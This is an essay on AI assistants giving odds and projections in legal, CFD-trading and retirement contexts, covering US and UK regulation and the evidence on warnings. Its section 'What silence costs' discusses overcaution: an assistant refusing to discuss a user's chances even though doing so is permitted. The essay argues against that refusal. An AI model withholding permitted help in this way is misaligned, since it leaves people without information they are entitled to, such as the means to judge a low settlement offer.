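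When Dana asks an assistant directly, there may be no lawyer bound by these rules. The company that runs the assistant has no duty under Rule 2.1 to be candid with her. In the United States, the main restriction comes from laws against the unauthorised practice of law, which bar people without a licence from doing lawyers' work. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, from IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, describes these laws as vague, inconsistently enforced and different in every state.

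Courts often distinguish general legal information from advice that applies the law to someone's facts. Statements of odds are hard to classify this way. "About half of these claims succeed" looks like information, and "you have a 20% chance" looks like advice. "12 of 60 similar claims succeeded" could be either, because it reports past results, but someone had to study the person's facts to decide which claims were similar.

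The law in England and Wales is more permissive. It reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation and appearing in court, to authorised people, and general legal advice isn't one of them. Businesses that advise on employment claims may still need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority under its rules on claims management.

A pending American case may show how far the older laws extend. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, describes the insurer's allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and a year later asked her lawyer about reopening it. He said the release she had signed prevented this. She then turned to ChatGPT, and Nippon argues that by assisting her, OpenAI practised law without a licence. Illinois has barred corporations from providing legal services since 1917, but Nippon sued under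 an older law written for unlicensed individuals.

### The robot lawyer

Consumer law can also hold companies to account for what they promise. DoNotPay, an online subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, charged it with making false and unsupported claims. According to the FTC, the company had neither tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer nor hired lawyers to check its quality. One glowing quotation that DoNotPay attributed to the *Los Angeles Times* came from a high-school student's opinion piece.

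The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, finalised in January 2025, requires it to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The order also bars it from claiming that its service operates like a human lawyer, or making any claim about how well the service performs, without competent and reliable evidence. Such evidence means objective tests or studies, conducted by qualified people using methods the profession accepts as accurate.

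The order binds only DoNotPay and doesn't stop it from giving legal advice or estimating the odds of winning a case, but its standard of evidence would suit any company that advertised an assistant's forecasts. Under that standard, a company that promised "accurate case predictions" would need a record of its forecasts and of how the cases ended, which no one asks of a human lawyer. But the order concerns what a company claims about its product, so a company that promised nothing could give Dana a badly wrong estimate without breaking a similar order.

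Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the case against DoNotPay but said his vote did not endorse the State Bar of California's claim that the company had practised law without a licence. He doubted that aggressively enforcing lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice.

### States moving in opposite directions

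The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) would restrict assistants more tightly by making chatbot operators liable for damage caused by "impersonating" licensed professionals. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the bill would more broadly restrict "substantive" responses that would count as unauthorised practice if a person gave them, and users could sue for their losses. A notice that the chatbot isn't human would be no defence. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026.

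In Colorado, by contrast, the state's attorney regulator adopted a policy in September 2025 that gives low priority to prosecuting developers of legal-help tools, according to a report quoted in EDRM's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* (2026). Minutes from a Utah Supreme Court committee (2026) record that the court seemed interested in exemptions for AI and open to using disclaimers as part of them.

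Utah has also run a "sandbox", a supervised scheme in which businesses could test services that would otherwise be unauthorised practice while the state observed the results (Utah Courts, 2026, draft report). In *Modernizing unauthorized practice of law regulations to embrace technology*, the National Center for State Courts recommends sandboxes as one of three possible reforms, along with permitting vetted AI tools and redefining unauthorised practice. A sandbox would be a good place to require assistants to log the odds they give and compare them with outcomes.

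Constitutional law may limit what states can forbid. Upsolve, a non-profit, sued New York in 2022 to let people without law licences advise defendants in debt-collection lawsuits. The Pro Bono Institute's *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law* reports that a federal appeals court overturned Upsolve's early victory in September 2025 and told the lower court to apply a less demanding test, intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a state must still show that a rule serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The case concerned human advisers, so it doesn't settle whether a company can claim the same protection for an AI assistant's answers.

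### The case for leaving the odds to a lawyer

A lawyer can look for the fact that decides the case. Dela Torre's lawyer allegedly knew that she had signed a release, which could not have been learned from a base rate for disability claims. A lawyer can also read the personnel file, question a witness and revise the estimate when the employer responds. An assistant that answers once, from one side's account, can do little of this.

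English solicitors must also carry insurance, and a client who loses money through negligent advice can complain to an ombudsman or sue. But if an AI assistant tells Dana that she has a 20% chance of winning, and she gives up a claim that any competent solicitor would have called strong, she may have no practical way to recover the money.

Mistakes by a widely used assistant also affect more people than one lawyer's mistakes do. If 1,000 lawyers each estimate one worker's claim, some will be too hopeful and others too gloomy. An assistant that wrongly gives all 1,000 workers the same low figure pushes all of their settlements down, and employers who learn of the figure can lower their offers to match.

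However, the argument about responsibility is weaker for odds than for other kinds of advice. Lawyers are answerable for the work behind an estimate but hardly ever for its calibration. A client can prove that a solicitor missed a deadline or failed to read a contract, but she can rarely prove from one lost case that a 70% estimate should have been 50%. Courts also allow for reasonable differences of professional judgment, and law firms don't usually publish their past forecasts.

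### What silence costs

"Ask a lawyer" is good advice for someone who can afford one. In the earlier calculation, a hearing was worth an average of £473 to Dana after £3,000 in legal fees, so another £500 for an opinion on her prospects would cost more than she could expect to gain. She may get free help from a trade union or an advice charity, but plenty of workers can't. Utah's standard for its sandbox, quoted in an article by Thomson Reuters, was whether a service is better than "the absolute nothing" that people currently have. An assistant might easily meet that standard even if it does worse than a good solicitor.

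The employer probably has a lawyer. Even if it would rather pay several thousand pounds than go to a hearing, it can open with £1,000 and see whether Dana accepts. If her assistant explains unfair dismissal law at length but won't discuss her chances, she has no way to tell that the offer is low.

British law doesn't fully close this gap. A private settlement agreement can normally waive an unfair dismissal claim only if the worker has received independent advice. Section 203 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 requires that advice to cover the agreement's terms and effect, including its effect on her right to bring a claim, but it doesn't require the adviser to estimate what the claim is worth. A settlement through Acas needs no independent advice.

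An assistant's silence about the odds is especially hard to defend when it will also draft the claim. Kalish cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in more than 18% of filings by Americans without lawyers. A tool that helps people sue without ever discussing their chances will encourage hopeless cases as readily as strong ones, and its users will bear the consequences. A law like New York's could make this worse, because a company would risk paying damages for a wrong estimate but not for withholding a useful one.

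The argument for silence justifies limiting how an assistant gives odds, but not a general refusal to give them. *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services* (Markovich, 2026) argues that regulators should focus on the risk of harm from legal tools instead of whether the tools may exist. Under that approach, an assistant could give Dana the base rate for her stage of the process and adjust it for facts she can document. It should refer her to a professional, free if possible, before she signs away a claim or commits thousands of pounds to one. If she says she has already signed a valid release, it should tell her that she probably has no claim left, even if she was hoping for a second opinion.

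## Loss-rate warnings shown to retail traders

Suppose Dana settles her claim for £5,000 and asks an assistant whether she could live off trading while she looks for work. Her solicitor could describe her prospects without giving a number, but a British company that sells contracts for difference (CFDs) must show her the percentage of its retail accounts that lose money, in a sentence such as "76% of retail investor accounts lose money when trading CFDs with this provider."

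A contract for difference (CFD) is a bet on the price of something the customer doesn't own, such as a share, a currency or a stock market index. When the customer closes the bet, one side pays the other the change in price. CFDs are called leveraged because the customer puts down only part of the position's value. With leverage of 20:1, a customer who puts down £1,000 gets a £20,000 position in the FTSE 100 index. If the index falls by 2%, the customer loses £400, compared with £20 on £1,000 in an ordinary index fund. A 5% fall would lose the whole £1,000. Some British providers used to offer leverage of 500:1, at which a 0.2% fall would lose the whole amount.

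### What providers must display

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) introduced the warning in August 2018 as one of five conditions for selling CFDs to the public. Under ESMA (2018), providers also had to cap leverage at levels from 30:1 to 2:1, close a customer's positions once their funds fell below half the required deposit, stop offering bonuses, and ensure that no customer lost more than the money in their account. These rules were temporary, but ESMA later reported that many national regulators had adopted similar ones permanently. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) adopted its permanent rules in August 2019.

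Each provider recalculates its percentage every three months, using the previous 12 months. An account counts as losing if its CFD profits and losses, including those on open positions and after all charges, add up to less than zero. Accounts that held no CFD in that period are excluded, and deposits and withdrawals are ignored. The final British rules, in the FCA's *Restricting contract for difference products sold to retail clients* (2019), treat an account with exactly zero change as profitable. They also require firms to keep records for five years of the accounts they counted, so the regulator can check the percentage, which isn't possible with most lawyers' estimates.

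ESMA told new providers, which have no loss record to report, to say that between 74% and 89% of retail accounts lose money. The range came from studies in several EU countries, according to RPC's *ESMA cracks down on the sale of binary options and CFDs* (2018), and average losses in those studies ran from €1,600 to €29,000. The FCA followed Austria and chose "the vast majority" instead. That seems a step backwards, because people interpret such phrases differently.

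Pound Sterling Live's *Even at Major UK Brokers, Most CFD Accounts Lost Money, Report Finds* gives the share of losing accounts as about 68% for IG and CMC Markets, 76% for Plus500 and over 81% for Swissquote. Lower charges could account for some of the gap of 13 percentage points between IG and Swissquote, but so could a different mix of customers. Peshev (2021), in *Analysing CFD Retail Investors’ Performance in a Post MiFID II Environment*, found that having little money in the account and committing a large share of it to open positions were among the biggest contributors to losses. A firm that attracts many such customers will have a higher percentage of losing accounts even if it charges the same. Dana would have the same trading habits at either firm, so choosing IG over Swissquote might not improve her chances by the full 13 points.

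### What the percentage leaves out

The warning omits how much people lose. Two providers with 100 customers each could both display a 75% loss rate but have very different results. At the first, 75 customers might lose £200 each and 25 gain £600 each, for an average of zero. At the second, the losers might lose £4,000 each and the winners still gain £600, for an average loss of £2,850. One respondent to the FCA's consultation suggested publishing the average loss or the full spread of results. The FCA kept the simpler warning, which it said contained the key information.

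An average would have shown whether a few large gains made up for many small losses. They did among the California plaintiffs who went to trial, where the group came out ahead even though most plaintiffs did worse than the last offer. They didn't with CFDs, according to the consultation paper, the FCA's *Restricting contract for difference products sold to retail clients* (2018), which reports that retail customers lost £268.4 million between August and October 2017, after subtracting the winners' profits.

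The loss rate also doesn't reflect how long people traded. Someone who placed one losing bet and left counts the same as someone who traded every day for a year. Because the rate covers only the past 12 months, a customer who lost £5,000 two years ago and made £10 in the past year counts as profitable.

The percentage also counts accounts rather than people. A trader who lost £1,000 with one provider and made £100 with another would be a loser in the first firm's figure and a winner in the second's. Some people use CFDs to protect investments they already own, so a loss on the CFD may accompany a gain elsewhere. The figure covers only customers whom the firm classes as retail. The FCA has warned that some firms encourage customers to become "elective professionals" or send them to overseas affiliates, where they lose protections. Their results then drop out of the retail percentage, which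 could rise or fall depending on who leaves.

### The traders who kept going

The best-known figure for day trading is much higher than any of these. In *Day Trading for a Living?*, Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti (2019) followed everyone who began day trading Brazilian stock index futures, another leveraged product, between 2013 and 2015. Of those who continued for more than 300 days, 97% lost money and only 0.4% earned more than a bank teller, about $54 a day.

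The 97% loss rate applies only to people who persisted for 300 sessions. Finance Magnates reports that about 30% of those who traded for a single day made a profit. LeCompte's *Day Trading a Bust?* mentions the 19,646 people who started and the 3% who made money in the same sentence, with the 300-session requirement in brackets. A hurried reader could take 3% as the success rate for all beginners.

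| Group | Share that lost money |
|---|---|
| Brazilian futures traders, one day only | About 70% |
| CFD accounts at IG and CMC Markets | About 68% |
| CFD accounts at seven UK firms before the 2018 rules | 78% |
| CFD accounts at Swissquote | Over 81% |
| Brazilian futures traders, more than 300 days | 97% |

The loss rate among persistent traders can be this high even if they are no worse than the others, because luck is less likely to offset a small average loss the longer they trade. For example, a trader might lose £10 a day on average, with a standard deviation of £100. If her daily results are independent and follow a bell curve, she has a 46% chance of being ahead after one day. After 300 days, her expected loss is £3,000, but the standard deviation of her total is only about £1,700 because good and bad days partly cancel out. Her chance of being ahead has then fallen to 4%.

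LeCompte, summarising later research on 39,744 Brazilian day traders, reports that decisions to quit were linked to whether the last day had been profitable and how often the person had won in the past, but not to the size of the losses or to overall profitability. Someone who wins a little on most days and occasionally loses a lot may therefore carry on, so the traders who remain aren't necessarily more skilled. The compulsory CFD warning doesn't help with this mistake, because it too leaves out the size of the losses and gives only the share of accounts that lose money.

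Two studies offer more encouraging results, but the traders in them had little in common with a warehouse worker who has £5,000. Barber, Lee and colleagues (2004) describe one in which 15 day traders made money over three months in 2000. They were professionals who used a firm's capital and paid no commission. The other study followed ten extremely active traders in Shanghai.

The right figure for Dana depends on her plan. If she wants to try a few small trades, 97% is too pessimistic. If she wants to live off trading, she would have to persist, so the Brazilian result is the better guide, even though it comes from a different country and product. The 0.4% figure is more relevant still, because she would need a wage and not just a profit.

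### Whether warnings change what people do

Experiments show fairly clearly that good warnings improve understanding. The FCA cites research in which the share of people who understood that CFD traders were likely to lose money rose from 54% to 91.5% when they saw a standardised warning, though this was an easy test if the warning supplied the answer. Mullett, Smart and Stewart (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Warning Content for Contract for Difference Products*, showed British internet users an advert and a webpage for an invented CFD. Compared with the kind of warning then in use, a proposed new warning on the webpage improved understanding on two of three measures. Changing the warning in the advert as well did not improve understanding further.

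The FCA's later tests came closer to measuring decisions. In *Going beyond 'capital at risk'* (Delias, Farghly and colleagues, 2022), 14,250 people browsed a mock investment website. Everyone saw shares with the usual warning, "Your capital is at risk", then either a crowdfunding investment or a cryptoasset. For this second investment, some saw the same small warning, and others saw a larger one on a red background, such as "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all your money." The new warnings improved comprehension and made the investment seem riskier. People were also less likely to recommend it to an imaginary friend, and those who did suggested smaller amounts.

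None of the wordings gave a loss rate. The only percentage was the share of British adults who owned the investment, which was meant to show that it was less popular than people thought. In *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments*, Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues (2022) report that no version of the new warning improved comprehension more than the others, at least for crowdfunding. They note that the choices were hypothetical and that a test with people's own money would be a useful next step.

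A warning can improve people's understanding a lot while hardly changing their choices. Feddersen, Gilchrist and colleagues (2020), in *Choosing wisely*, tested a warning that people could lose everything they put into mini-bonds, which are risky loans to companies. The warning improved comprehension but made people only slightly less likely to choose mini-bonds over a savings account. They also cite a review by the Dutch and Australian regulators, which concluded that financial disclosures often have no effect on behaviour.

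Warnings can also backfire. In an experiment by Delias and her co-authors, the stronger warning on the risky product made ordinary shares look safer. In *Blackbird’s alarm call or nightingale’s lullaby?* (2018), Mullett, Smart and Stewart added warnings and other balancing information to short social media adverts. People clicked on fewer adverts and were 7–14% less likely to choose the product that suited the needs they had been assigned, probably because they had read less about the alternatives.

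A warning may also put people off investments that would be good for them. TISA's *Risk Warnings Summary Report* (2024) describes an experiment in which adding long-run returns to the warning on mainstream investments raised the amount invested by 21% among women and 7% among men. TISA represents the investment industry, which would gain from softer warnings. Its concern is still reasonable for a diversified fund held for 20 years, but it hardly applies to CFDs, on which customers as a group lose money.

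### The number and the leverage limits

After the 2018 rules took effect, British retail customers' total losses over three months were £77.3 million, or 29%, lower than in the same months of 2017. This drop cannot be attributed to the warning, because the leverage limits, the ban on bonuses and the other protections began on the same day. Market conditions may also have differed between the two years.

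Separate evidence supports the leverage limits. The FCA used data from before the rules to compare one provider that had lowered its limits with four that had not. Lower limits reduced trading volumes by 28%, while results as a percentage of the amount traded hardly changed, so customers lost less because they traded less. The displayed percentage is a poor measure of whether the rules worked, because a customer who loses £2,500 instead of £5,000 is much better off but her account still counts as a losing one. The FCA accepted that the share of losing accounts might not improve.

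The warning may still have deterred some people from trading. The number of active retail customers fell by 72,783, from about 279,000. If both counts use the same monthly measure, that is a drop of 26%, and the average loss per active account barely changed, from about £960 to £930. Most of the fall in total losses would then be due to fewer people trading. But larger deposits and the end of bonuses would also drive people away, and the FCA recognised that some customers had probably moved to overseas firms.

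No study appears to have isolated how the displayed percentage affects real trading. With the regulator's permission, a provider could test this by showing a random half of new applicants a warning with the percentage and the rest a warning without it, while offering both groups the same leverage. Researchers could also check whether fewer people open accounts after a quarterly update raises a provider's percentage.

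### Readers who expect to be the exception

Earlier experience gives some reason to doubt that a warning alone would stop many determined people. Before 2018, providers had to test whether CFDs were appropriate for a new customer. At firms covering most of the British market, between 20% and 48% of retail customers failed, but the firms let them trade after showing them a risk warning. It isn't clear how many others decided not to trade after reading the warning.

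Repetition probably makes the warnings less effective. Hayes and her co-authors report that investors often see "your capital is at risk" as "white noise". Someone who opens a trading app every morning could also stop noticing a percentage that changes by a point or two each quarter, although nobody seems to have tested this for CFDs. Providers also have little reason to make the warning noticeable. A 2009 review by the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, found that CFD firms often disguised or obscured their risk warnings. When the FCA later proposed placing the loss rate at the top of the webpage, two firms said it should go at the bottom.

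The other problem with the warning is that a confident reader can believe that 76% of accounts lose money and still assume that hers will be among the 24% that don't. This isn't necessarily irrational, since some people do have better odds than others, but she needs a reason to think she is one of them.

In one experiment, the FCA asked people to certify that they were wealthy or experienced enough to buy high-risk investments. More than half did so, although only 16% of people in a separate survey said they met the criteria. Asking for evidence reduced the share, but adding a time delay and another risk statement did not seem to reduce it further. Some people dropped out when they had to provide evidence, so the request may have worked partly because it was a nuisance, though describing experience is also harder than ticking a box to claim it.

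Unlike a warning banner, an AI assistant can ask Dana about her own situation. It could first tell her that about three in four CFD accounts lose money over a year, that long-term day traders have done much worse in the best comparable data, and that very few of them earned a living wage. It could then ask how much she can afford to lose, how long she plans to trade, and what her results have been so far, after charges. If she says she made money in four of the last five months, it should ask how much she lost in the fifth, because that loss could exceed her gains.

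## Retirement and investment projections under advisers' rules

Dana may decide not to trade and instead ask what her £5,000 would be worth if she left it in a diversified fund until she retires in 30 years. The answer is a projection, which estimates a future investment value or income from assumed returns. Stock market records contain too few separate 30-year periods to supply a reliable base rate, so the projection depends heavily on its assumptions. Two advisers who agree on every assumption can still truthfully give her figures more than £10,000 apart.

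### One fund, several correct answers

Suppose the fund follows a standard model called lognormal growth, with a drift of 7% a year and a volatility of 15%. Drift is the rate at which the average outcome grows, and volatility measures how widely returns vary from year to year. After 30 years the mean outcome is e^(0.07 × 30), or about 8.2 times the original sum.

The median is lower than the mean because a percentage gain does not fully offset an equal percentage loss. For example, £100 that gains 20% and then loses 20% ends at £96. To account for this, the model subtracts half the square of the volatility, about 1.1 percentage points, from the drift. This leaves typical growth of 5.875% a year and a median multiple of e^(0.05875 × 30), or about 5.8. The logarithm of the multiple follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15 × √30, or 0.82. One outcome in ten falls more than 1.28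 standard deviations below the median, so the tenth percentile is about 2.0 times the original sum.

| Outcome after 30 years | Multiple | Value of £5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth percentile | 2.0 | £10,200 |
| Median | 5.8 | £29,100 |
| Mean | 8.2 | £40,800 |
| Ninetieth percentile | 16.7 | £83,500 |

Only about a third of outcomes reach the mean, so if an assistant told Dana to "expect £40,800", it would be using the word correctly in its statistical sense, but she would probably end up with less. An insurer can rely on the mean because it pays many separate awards. Thousands of savers in the same fund can't, because poor returns over 30 years would affect all of them.

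Charges and inflation matter about as much as the choice of average. A 1% annual fee lowers the median from £29,100 to £21,600. If prices also rise by 2.5% a year, that £21,600 will buy what about £10,300 buys today. At the tenth percentile, the fee and inflation leave Dana with £3,600 in today's money, less than she put in.

### How a simulation arrives at 85%

The order of returns matters when a retired person withdraws money from a fund every year. Suppose she starts with £100,000 and withdraws £20,000 at the end of each year for three years. If the fund loses 20%, then gains 10%, then gains 25%, she finishes with £37,500. If the same returns come in reverse order, she finishes with £56,400, mainly because the 25% gain comes before she has withdrawn anything. If she had withdrawn nothing, the order would have made no difference.

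Planners account for uncertain returns with Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random return for the first year, applies it to the savings and subtracts a year's spending. It does the same for each following year until the money runs out or the plan ends, perhaps at age 95. It simulates a thousand or more futures this way and counts those in which the money lasted. As Income Lab, a company that sells a rival planning method, explains, a plan whose money lasted in 850 out of 1,000 futures gets a "probability of success" of 85%, and that score is only as good as the assumptions behind it.

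The count gives all 150 failures equal weight. Suppose two retirees each want to spend £30,000 a year, and each has a plan with an 85% success rate. The first gets £24,000 a year from lifelong pensions, so she would still have 80% of her planned income if her savings ran out. The second gets £3,000 a year from his pensions, so he would have only 10%. The count also gives running out of money at 72 the same weight as running out at 94, an age that many people don't reach.

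The probability of success also treats all successes alike, whether £1 is left at the end or £2 million. ThinkAdvisor's *'Probability of Success' Doesn't Mean What Your Clients Think It Means* (2024) says that a score of 100% means the clients could have spent more in every simulated future and still met their other goals. It argues that the measure makes people anxious and leads them to underspend. A retiree who cuts back on heating to raise her score from 85% to 95% may be giving up comfort for money she will probably leave behind.

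The score also depends heavily on the assumed return. On the assumptions in the table, Dana has an 85% chance of ending with at least £12,400. With a drift of 6% her chance falls to 75%, and with 5% it falls to 62%. No one knows the right drift for the next 30 years to within a percentage point. The random error from using only 1,000 simulated futures is smaller, about two points either way. Running a million would therefore make the score look more exact but not much more accurate.

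These scores are harder to check against results than a lawyer's forecasts. A planner would have to wait decades to see whether 85% of the plans that scored 85% succeeded. By then most clients would have changed their spending, so the original plans would never be properly tested.

### Saying what would have to change

Many simulations assume that spending will rise with inflation regardless of how markets perform. According to Advisor Perspectives' *The Problems with Monte Carlo are in Your Mind* (2023), this assumption is made partly because it is easier to compute, and it produces unrealistic results over long periods. People usually notice when their savings are shrinking. Income Lab argues in another paper that retirees rarely experience true failure and instead adjust their spending up or down.

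Some planners would therefore relabel the 15% as a "probability of adjustment". The label suits the first retiree, who can probably manage a modest cut. But it would hide a serious risk from someone who already spends everything on rent and food and has nothing left to cut. The case for new labels also rests more on planners' experience and reasoning than on experiments with clients, and some of its proponents sell a competing product.

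Stating the adjustment in pounds is more useful. Suppose a retiree has £300,000 and spends £15,000 a year, or 5% of it. If her savings fell to £240,000, the same spending would take 6.25%, and a cut to £12,000 would bring it back to 5%. An assistant could tell her, "You can start at £15,000 a year. If your savings drop below £240,000, plan to spend £250 a month less until they recover." The assistant would still need a simulation to choose sensible thresholds and estimate how often she would reach them. But she would find it much easier to judge whether she could live on £250 a month less than if she were told only "85%".

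### The American ban and its exceptions

American brokers have long worked under a general ban on predicting or projecting performance in their communications. The ban is in Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that regulates brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA explains in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) that the ban protects investors who may not be able to understand the risks and limitations of projections.

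The ban doesn't cover a calculator that shows the result of assumptions without predicting how likely they are. This exemption makes sense for teaching compound growth, but it also lets users enter optimistic returns. If Dana enters a return of 10% a year for 30 years, the calculator will show her £5,000 growing to £87,200, which is above the ninetieth percentile in the earlier table. The rule treats that figure as arithmetic, but it would treat a broker's written forecast of £29,100 as a projection.

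Tools that estimate probabilities have their own exception. FINRA's predecessor, NASD, once read the ban as covering them, but proposed to relax that reading in *Notice to Members 02-51*. The resulting rule took effect in 2005 and is now FINRA's *2214. Requirements for the Use of Investment Analysis Tools*. It lets brokers offer customers interactive tools that simulate the likelihood of various investment outcomes. The tool must describe its method, limitations and key assumptions, explain that results may vary with each use and over time, and disclose whether it favours certain securities and why. It must also display a fixed warning that its projections are hypothetical and not guarantees. FINRA can demand access to the tool and require changes.

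These conditions make the assumptions visible, but they don't require the tool to report how large a shortfall would be. A retirement simulator could therefore comply while giving every user's result only as a probability, such as 85%.

### What changed in October 2026

The SEC approved a further exception on 15 October 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *The SEC Just Let Brokers Put a Target Return in Writing*). Brokers may now present a projected or targeted return for a security, portfolio or strategy under three conditions (Almazora, 2026, *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*). The firm must have written policies designed to ensure that the communication is relevant to the likely finances and goals of its intended audience. It must give that audience enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations. It must also keep records of where the figure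 came from.

Dana is unlikely to see these projections. FINRA intends them for investors with the expertise and resources to analyse them, and generally rules out sending them to a mass retail audience. Its February notice added that an investor's interest in high returns isn't enough to make a projection relevant to them. An assistant could usefully follow the same principle, since nearly everyone who asks about returns wants high ones.

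FINRA weakened its proposal before the SEC approved it. The February version required a "reasonable basis" for a projection's assumptions, which FINRA called foundational because projections could otherwise rest on guesswork. It also required firms to say whether the projection was net of fees and why actual results might differ. FINRA dropped all three express requirements in June. In *Response to Comments*, Savage (2026) argues on FINRA's behalf that the general ban on misleading, exaggerated or unwarranted statements already covers these requirements. He writes that FINRA has not identified a case in which a projection without a reasonable basis could comply with its rules.

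That may be legally right, but a specific duty is easier to follow and to check. A firm that must state whether a return is net of fees can't overlook the question, whereas under the final rule it has to work out for itself that leaving this out would mislead people. In Dana's case, a 1% fee lowered the median outcome by £7,500.

Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns* reports that the state securities regulators' association asked FINRA to allow projections to retail investors only alongside a recommendation, which would trigger the broker's duty to act in the customer's best interest. The association also wanted firms' policies to ensure that these investors had the expertise to understand the projections. FINRA declined to limit projections to recommendations and said its existing standards would protect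 customers in other cases.

The fund industry made the opposite case. According to FindKnowDo's *ICI Backs FINRA Proposal Permitting Projections in Marketing to Retail Investors*, the Investment Company Institute argued that hypothetical performance, with safeguards, can help people understand volatility and compound returns and plan for goals such as retirement. The institute represents companies that sell funds, but its point about retirement is sound, because people need some estimate of what their savings will become to decide how much to save.

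FINRA applies the same conditions to targets and projections because the audience may not notice the difference. A projection estimates what an investment will return, usually from past data and a model, while a target is an aspiration and may involve no forecast. If a fund's brochure gives a target of 8% a year and an investor asks an assistant what the fund will return, "8%" would be the wrong answer even though it matches the brochure.

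### Three weeks of results, a year of promises

Investment advisers, whom the SEC regulates directly, could already advertise projections under its Marketing Rule. The rule classifies targeted and projected returns as hypothetical performance, along with the results of model portfolios and back-tests, which apply a strategy to data from before the strategy was used. Advisers must have policies to ensure that the figures are relevant to the intended audience, and must explain the assumptions and risks. LexBlog notes that the category excludes results from interactive analysis tools, so the SEC, like FINRA, distinguishes advertisements from tools that respond to the user's own information.

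The first case under the amended rule shows that a correctly calculated projection can still mislead. SEC (2023) reports that Titan, an adviser that reached retail investors through a mobile app, advertised "annualized" results as high as 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy. The advertisements didn't disclose that the figure assumed the strategy's first three weeks would repeat for a whole year. If Titan compounded the returns, a gain of about 21% in three weeks would produce this figure. Mayer Brown's *5 takeaways from SEC's first marketing rule action* (2023) adds that the three-week result came from a hypothetical account in which no one had traded.

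Titan settled without admitting or denying the findings, which also covered custody of clients' assets and other failures. It agreed to pay $192,454 in disgorgement and interest and an $850,000 penalty. An assistant can make the same mistake on a smaller scale when a user says she made 4% last month and asks what that comes to in a year. The compounded answer is 60%, but giving it without question assumes that she will earn 4% every month.

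### British rules that supply the assumptions

Britain's FCA allows projections but controls how firms make them. Its Conduct of Business Sourcebook requires communications to be fair, clear and not misleading. Firms can't make past performance the most prominent feature of a communication, and they must warn that it isn't a reliable guide to the future. They must base forecasts on reasonable assumptions supported by objective data, and can't base them on simulated past performance. If a forecast uses returns before charges, the firm must disclose the effect of those charges. FINRA removed an express duty of this kind.

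The FCA has also prescribed the assumptions for some products. From April 2014 its rules for standard projections of personal pensions set maximum growth rates of 2%, 5% and 8% a year. Over 30 years those rates would turn £5,000 into about £9,100, £21,600 and £50,300, before charges and inflation. Three figures are much better than one, but they come without probabilities, so a saver can't tell how likely the £50,300 outcome is.

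Banning forecasts and prescribing common rates are both meant to stop sellers from choosing flattering assumptions. If every fund could advertise its own forecast, the most optimistic one would attract the most money, and customers would discover the error decades too late. A ban removes the temptation to exaggerate but leaves customers to guess. That may be acceptable for someone choosing between two funds, who can compare charges and risk instead. A pension saver needs some figure to plan with, and common rates at least stop providers from competing on optimism. However, a prescribed rate can be wrong, in which case every provider's customers receive the same wrong number.

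The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force for most products since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must communicate in a way that helps customers make properly informed decisions, and where appropriate they must test whether customers understand. A firm that quoted Dana the mean would therefore have trouble defending itself by pointing to a correct definition in the small print. It would need to know whether customers thought £40,800 was a typical result.

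### Which rules reach an AI assistant

Most of these duties fall on the firm, whatever technology it uses. FINRA reminded brokers in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other tools, and the FCA said in 2025 that it would rely on its existing rules for AI instead of writing new ones. An authorised firm that offers its customers an AI assistant is therefore responsible for what the assistant tells them.

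A broker's assistant could move between several of FINRA's categories in one conversation, probably without Dana noticing. If she asks what £5,000 becomes at 6% a year, the assistant is acting as a calculator. If she asks how likely she is to reach £20,000, it is acting as an investment analysis tool, and Rule 2214 requires disclosures. If she asks what a particular fund will return, it is making a projection, which the firm generally couldn't send to a mass retail audience.

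The record-keeping condition would be hard to meet if an assistant produces a return figure from memory. Savage writes that a firm using someone else's projection wouldn't normally have to verify every assumption, but should evaluate the source and assess whether the available information supports the figure. If a language model writes "stocks return about 7% a year" from memory, the firm can't point to a source. The firm would do better to give the model an approved set of assumptions and have ordinary software do the calculation, so that the same question always gets the same answer.

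FINRA's rules bind its members, and a technology company that runs a general-purpose assistant usually isn't one. In Britain, a business generally needs authorisation to advise people on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, but not to explain compound growth. This boundary resembles the one between legal information and legal advice, and an assistant can cross it just as easily. People may therefore be asking most often the assistants whose companies have the fewest duties about projections.

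### Testing what assistants say about returns

An early test gives some reason for caution about a language model's own forecasts. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) gave models records of past stock returns and compared their forecasts with people's forecasts and with actual returns. The models put too much weight on recent performance, as people do, and their forecasts were optimistic compared with both past and later returns. They were better at judging risk. When asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, they gave better-calibrated ones than people had in surveys.

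Current models are far more capable, so these results may not hold for today's assistants, and the test is worth repeating. The study was also about forecasts for individual stocks, whereas most savers need help with a diversified fund over decades. For them, the assistant's assumptions and the result it presents first matter more than its skill at predicting next month's returns.

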